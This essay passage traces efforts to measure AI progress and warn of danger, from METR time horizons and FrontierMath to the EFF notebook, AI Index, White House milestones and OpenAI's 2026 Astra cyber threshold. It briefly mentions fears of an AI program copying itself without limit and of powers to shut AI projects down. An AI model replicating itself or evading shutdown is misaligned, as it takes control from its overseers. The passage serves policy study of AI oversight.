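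METR's tasks can only measure time horizons up to a limit, however. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can give little more than a lower bound for the strongest models.

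Longer tasks would help only briefly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, models need less than two months to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 16-hour one. If METR doubled the range of its tasks to 32 hours, it would gain another four months, but it would have to measure how long skilled people take on work that fills most of a week. Each further doubling would add four more months and take about twice as much of people's time.

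Epoch AI tried to give models more room to improve with FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when the set came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

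The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark with 43 problems in this tier. Errors in the test may have caused some of the early failures, but even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would still have solved fewer than one in ten of the rest.

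A yearly report could have recorded Tier 4 near the bottom one year and near the top the next, with nothing in between. GLUE had lasted about as long. Programs passed its human baseline 13 months after its release.

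## Whether the projects were meant to warn anyone, and who would have acted

A test that stays useful for only a year can still give warning if someone is watching the scores and has already decided what to do when they rise. None of the early projects had arranged for this. This was a failure only if their makers were trying to warn someone, and their writing from the time suggests that most had a more modest aim.

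### What the makers said they wanted

EFF came closest to using the language of early warning. Its launch post said that badly designed machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and entrench inequality, and that people must be able to anticipate such problems "before they arise, rather than playing catch-up with the technology". EFF had journalists, policymakers and ordinary users in mind, but it offered them only a public web page and did not promise to tell anyone when a score changed. Only EFF itself had a definite use for the data, in planning its legal and policy work.

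Yoav Shoham wanted the AI Index to give people a common set of facts so that they would not be "flying blind". He told Stanford News that it would be a "fact-based measuring stick" for charting progress, and the university's writer compared it with gross domestic product (GDP) and the S&P 500 share index. The comparison is apt because people follow GDP for many different reasons, and no one is required to take any particular action when it falls. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped fund the Index. Ray Perrault, a member of its steering committee, said in 2017 that banks and consulting firms had already been in touch.

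One of the questions AI Impacts asked was how much notice people should expect before disruptive change, according to *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017), an interview with Katja Grace. Grace's answer was fairly reassuring, since she had found that big jumps in technology are rare and shouldn't be the default expectation. But she was estimating how much warning the world would get, rather than giving the warning herself.

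Grace and her colleagues' paper on their 2016 survey opens with a similar reason for the work, that governments need to anticipate advances in AI better to adapt public policy. It does not say which policy should change, or at which forecast date.

Other people read more into some of these projects. In January 2018, Brundage named the EFF notebook and the AI Index as signs that people were starting to take AI forecasting more seriously. Jack Clark of OpenAI, who sat on the Index's steering committee, went further in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), telling the US Congress that the Index was "an AI measurement and forecasting project". That description is generous, because the Index published plenty of measurements but its one checkable forecast, about the SuperGLUE language test, came later and from members of the public.

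| Project | Main purpose | Best case for a different reading |
|---|---|---|
| EFF notebook | Public information | EFF wanted people to anticipate risks, and the notebook lists some frightening ones |
| AI Index | Public information | Clark called it a forecasting project |
| AI Impacts' trend studies | Forecasting | The aim was to keep advanced AI from taking humanity by surprise |
| 2016 survey | Forecasting | A co-author soon used its results to argue for urgent preparation |

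None of them was a warning project, though the EFF notebook's funding and its makers' private conversations strengthen the case for calling it one.

### The funder and a conversation in 2016

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI, recommended $199,000 for EFF to do preliminary work, led by Peter Eckersley, on policy questions about AI progress. It also gave AI Impacts $32,000 in December 2016, and later another $100,000 over two years, to work on strategic questions about those risks. These early projects were small even by their funder's standards. The three grants came to $331,000, less than the $345,000 that Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts for a single expert survey.

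The grant-maker had already discussed these dangers with EFF. On 26 May 2016, more than a year before the notebook opened, Eckersley and his colleague Jeremy Gillula talked to Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner of the grant-maker's staff. The notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), are mostly about the theft of AI programs and what might happen if a dangerous program got loose. Gillula expected progress to come through a gradual series of software releases, which would make the important moments hard to spot. But he thought important technical developments would probably have a lead period of one to two years.

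The same notes contain an estimate that an AI firm would need about ten years to build security good enough to stop expert thieves. A firm that waited for a signal with two years' warning would start eight years too late, and no improvement in the notebook could have made up the difference. Firms have to begin work this slow before the signal arrives. A short-notice signal helps only with things people can do quickly, such as delaying a release or restricting who may use a model.

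Eckersley also worried in that conversation that an aggressive AI program might reproduce rapidly and come to dominate, which probably explains the notebook's one-line entry on stopping an AI agent from copying itself without limit. He and Gillula were also uneasy about DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which the notebook mentions, because somebody might turn a winning program into malware. So Eckersley, at least, had particular disasters in mind when he chose what to list in the notebook, though he had no numbers for them.

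In 2017 Eckersley came close to issuing a warning. He told a journalist that the data he had collected supported the idea that the safety and security of AI systems was a relevant, "perhaps even urgent", field of research. That was a sensible conclusion, but he named no event, date or chart reading. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that such measurements would help officials much. In Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*, he argues that decision-makers need a general grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than they need fine-grained measures of progress.

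Calo had privacy and similar problems in mind, and he has a point about those, because a regulator can judge whether a face-recognition system is acceptable without knowing its exact error rate. But some dangers begin only when a program gets good enough at something, such as breaking into computers. Officials can decide what to do about such a danger based on their values, but they need to know how good the program is to decide when to act.

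### The White House asks for early warning

The clearest request for early warning came from the US government, eight months before EFF launched its notebook. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, recommended that the federal government monitor AI around the world to "get early warning of important changes arising elsewhere", in case US policy had to change.

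The council had a watcher in place already. In May 2016 it had set up a subcommittee on machine learning, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. One of its chairs was Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer. Eckersley and Gillula had mentioned Felten to Open Philanthropy that same month as someone who had probably thought about when the government should intervene in AI. Three of the report's recommendations describe who should tell whom:

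- The subcommittee should monitor AI and report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially about milestones. It should keep its list of milestones up to date and consider telling the public "when appropriate".
- The government should watch for the same milestones in other countries.
- Companies should keep the government informed, including about milestones they were likely to reach soon.

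The last of these would have helped most with lead time, because a company knows what it is training months before it publishes anything. The council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

For its milestones, the council asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching. Their answers fell into three groups, and it's possible to compare them with what had happened by the middle of 2020:

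| Sign of approaching general AI | The council's example | The position by mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | No such robot, but GPT-3 handled a wide range of language tasks |
| One method replaces several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Transformers had taken over much of language processing |
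| Somebody solves a specific hard problem, above all transfer learning | A program that learns English–Spanish translation, then picks up Chinese–French or Russian poetry much faster | BERT and the GPT models applied what they had learned from general text to many tasks |

This list is better for noticing GPT-3 than anything in the notebook or the Index, because the researchers were asked about generality, which is what changed. Anyone who had gone through the list honestly in 2019 would have had something to report on the second and third lines.

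They could also have found reasons not to report it. The milestones have no scores or dates, so officials could have disagreed about whether BERT had solved transfer learning or only made a start on it. The report also left out what the administration should do when it learned that a milestone had been reached. This may not have seemed urgent. In the covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, although according to a footnote in the same report, technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

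The report is dated 12 October 2016, which left the Obama administration 100 days to act on it. Under the plan, someone would monitor AI progress and someone would receive the findings. None of the measurement projects had both. But the plan didn't define what level of progress would trigger a response or what the response would be, and it depended on officials who were about to leave office.

### Jack Clark's request to Congress

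Eighteen months later Clark was asking Congress for something very similar, which suggests that regular federal monitoring had not become established. Nobody was responsible for measuring AI as a whole, though Clark credited several agencies with useful work: DARPA and its intelligence counterpart IARPA ran competitions on particular aspects of AI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was developing standards and metrics, and Congress's own research bodies were looking at the subject.

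Clark listed several things he could not find out while compiling the AI Index. Companies building self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard environments for testing. There was little information on where governments and businesses were using AI, and little coordinated work on whether it was ready for uses such as healthcare. He thought measuring AI was too large a task for volunteers and suggested that one agency, perhaps NIST, lead the country's measurement of AI. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995.

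Clark argued for this indirectly, saying that if more officials measured AI, more of them would understand it, and the government would make better policy. That may well be true, but it relies on somebody in the government drawing the right conclusion at the right time. He did not propose any measurement result that would oblige anyone to act. His request was oddly modest for someone who, when the members asked whether existing regulation was adequate, called this "a question of existential importance to basically the world", according to MeriTalk.

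According to FedScoop, the lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing agreed that the government needed metrics for AI. But the Commerce Department didn't announce an AI Safety Institute at NIST until November 2023, five and a half years after the hearing and a year after ChatGPT's release.

The Index reached legislators in the meantime, but mostly as evidence about the economy. Clark used it to show that US job advertisements requiring AI skills had grown 4.5 times since 2013, then asked for more doctoral fellowships. Someone who presented the Index to a Canadian parliamentary committee stressed that investment and patents were "going through the roof", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. These are proper uses of the data. People who want to raise an alarm do not usually start with patents, so these uses also fit the view that the Index was public information rather than a warning.

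Clark attached OpenAI's new Charter to his testimony. Unusually, it specifies a threshold, an action and an organisation that has agreed to take it. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

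The condition depended on a probability, but OpenAI did not say who would estimate it or from what evidence, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. None of the existing instruments could have supplied the estimate. The 2016 survey came closest, but its answers to two nearly equivalent questions were 77 years apart. OpenAI would also have been judging its own rival, with a strong commercial incentive to put the chance just below the threshold of one half.

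### What a good indicator would look like

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford who co-wrote the 2016 survey, set out the requirements for an indicator more carefully than anyone else at the time. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) begins with a scenario in which a leading laboratory realises that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe wanted researchers to work out beforehand what the laboratory, governments and everyone else should do then.

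Dafoe's agenda draws on three of the early projects. It refers readers to EFF's notebook for measures of performance and to AI Impacts for hardware prices, and it cites the survey for a roughly 10% chance that AI would outdo people at every task within a decade. Dafoe warned that these forecasts weren't especially reliable, but he still treated 10% as a reason to start work. This came closer than any other use of the survey to treating it as a warning.

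An appendix gives his conditions for a good forecasting target. If E is the event that matters, or its near approach, and Y means that the target has been reached, then he wanted:

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

The first condition keeps misses rare, because the target is almost always reached when the event is close. The second keeps the indicator from going off when no event is coming. Meeting both conditions is not enough to make an alarm trustworthy when the event is rare.

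Suppose the event has a 5% chance of being near in any given year, and the indicator is right 95% of the time whether or not it is near. Over 1,000 years, the event is near in 50, and the indicator detects it in 47.5 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 950 years, or another 47.5, so half of its alarms are false. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the indicator would have to give no alarm in about 99.4% of the uneventful years. No benchmark of the period had a long enough record to check such a figure.

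Dafoe's remaining conditions are more practical. A target should be clear enough that judges won't argue afterwards about what it meant. It should be uncertain in the near term, since people learn little from a set of events that each have less than a 1% chance of happening. Success at predicting it should be some evidence of success at longer forecasts, and a set of targets should cover the different routes to powerful AI without overlapping too much. He also noted that a target can stop being informative if people game it, or if it becomes a symbol and people work towards it for its own sake.

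The notebook does well on clarity, because a score on a fixed test leaves little to argue about. It does badly on relevance, since most of its solved metrics were Atari games. The White House milestones do well on relevance but badly on clarity. Dafoe did not name an indicator that passed all his tests. He said only that a response might one day be necessary, such as closely surveilling AI projects and having the power to shut them down. In slides the following year, Dafoe (2019) still listed "forecasting and indicators" as a topic for research.

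One report did use EFF's data in an explicit warning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, described what criminals, terrorists and hostile governments might do with the technology. It reproduced the notebook's ImageNet chart to show how quickly image recognition had improved. Eckersley, Clark, Dafoe and Toner were among the co-authors, so the people who measured AI were largely the same people who worried about it.

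Clark gave Congress examples of the misuse the group had in mind, such as better hacking tools, convincing fakes and cleaning robots converted to carry bombs. He did not think traditional controls would work on software that spreads so easily, and wanted developers to look at their own work as an attacker would. The ImageNet chart supports the point that AI was moving fast, but it has little to do with the choice of response, which would have been just as reasonable with an error rate of 5% as with 3%.

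### The objection that no signal would be enough

All these proposals assume that people would act on a good enough signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this assumption in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. Only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care, and five of eight groups of three real students did not report the smoke.

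Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to seem calm while checking whether the others are worried. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and Yudkowsky couldn't remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.

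He argued that AGI will produce smoke but never an alarm. Any advance will be open to dispute, because the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be ones that turn out easier than people thought. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, for example, people learned as much about chess as about AI. AlphaGo seemed to him a more general achievement, but he accepted that nobody could show that it meant AGI was ten years away, or that everyone else would believe it did.

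People developing a technology may not see it coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence he got two hesitant answers, one of them a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything.

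If he is right, better measurement would not have helped much. Even if the EFF notebook had been complete, up to date and free of mistakes, its readers would still have waited to see how others reacted. Some later events fit his view. GPT-3 hardly changed researchers' forecasts for human-level AI, and in October 2026 they still disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

The best reply to Yudkowsky's essay came from a reader in the comments, who pointed out that smoke is public too, so publicity can't be the whole reason people respond to fire alarms. They respond because schools have drilled them since childhood. If people picked some advance in AI beforehand, even a fairly arbitrary one, and practised how to respond, they might well respond that way when it came.

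Yudkowsky's own description of alarms supports this reply. If an alarm can work even though it is nearly always false, then an AI threshold doesn't have to prove that AGI is near. People only need to have agreed on it earlier, when nothing was at stake and nobody had to look frightened. Staff at a tsunami centre who see a magnitude of 7.9 don't have to persuade each other that the sea is dangerous, because somebody settled that question years before.

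But the comparison has limits. A false fire alarm sends people outside for a few minutes, whereas a laboratory that stops work for a false alarm may lose months and a great deal of money. Another commenter noted that people invented fire alarms for a frequent and observable threat, unlike a threat to humanity's existence. The reader who suggested drills doubted that an alarm was the right goal, because he thought people should already be working on safety. Yudkowsky agrees that they should, and Gillula's two numbers lead to the same conclusion.

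The objection is strongest for AGI as a whole, where researchers can't agree on what they are looking for. It is weaker for a specific dangerous ability. Researchers can test whether a program can break into a well-defended computer network, for example, and a company can decide in advance what it will do if the program succeeds.

### Designs that were meant to warn

People began to publish designs for such arrangements a few years later. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposed a way to find early signs of large changes in AI, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts would identify milestones on the way to an important outcome, then draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to the ones that depend on it. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would allow progress towards many others.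 Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with harmful effects of language models and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

The method improves on the White House list because Cremer and Whittlestone also asked how the milestones were connected, while the council only collected them. An official could see from the connections why a dull-looking technical result matters. Cremer and Whittlestone meant a canary to give regulators and the public time to influence a technology before it is in use everywhere.

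The weak point of a diagram showing which milestones depend on which others is that it relies on experts' judgment. Experts who answered the 2016 survey were roughly right about how many milestones would be reached within five years, but poor at predicting which ones, and drawing the diagram requires that second kind of knowledge. If they had drawn one in 2016, they might easily have made writing computer code depend on some form of common-sense reasoning. Anyone who waited for that reasoning as a warning sign would have missed AI learning to write code.

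In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials could quickly identify threats such as a strategically important new ability or the spread of a harmful system. They suggested starting with pilot projects. Clark had made much the same proposal to Congress three years earlier, but the 2021 version was much more detailed and added warning to its stated aims.

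One of the early projects, the AI Index, had a documented influence here. In his 2018 testimony, Clark wrote that working on AI measurement had "significantly influenced my thinking about ways the government could be more involved". His testimony in turn influenced the 2021 plan.

### A threshold that changed a release

By 2026 at least one company had rules that tied decisions to a model's capability level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote for itself, defines levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each one requires. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity at launch for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level, "Critical", and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

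On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later the company began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Outsiders had 27 days between the first public sign and the release.

This case had most of what the early projects lacked. OpenAI set a threshold beforehand, somebody tested the model against it, and the result changed what the company sold and to whom. But OpenAI also judged whether the model had crossed the threshold and chose the response. Clark and the White House had both wanted the government to know early. Here, the public at least learned of the danger from OpenAI's announcements.

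Finding security bugs, the ability in question, was the only problem that Eckersley and Nasser tagged "unsafe" in 2017, and they had no scores for it. There is no documented link between that entry and OpenAI's threshold. Personal connections exist but don't settle whether one influenced the other. Clark worked at OpenAI while he helped run the AI Index, but he had left to help found Anthropic, a rival laboratory, well before OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023.
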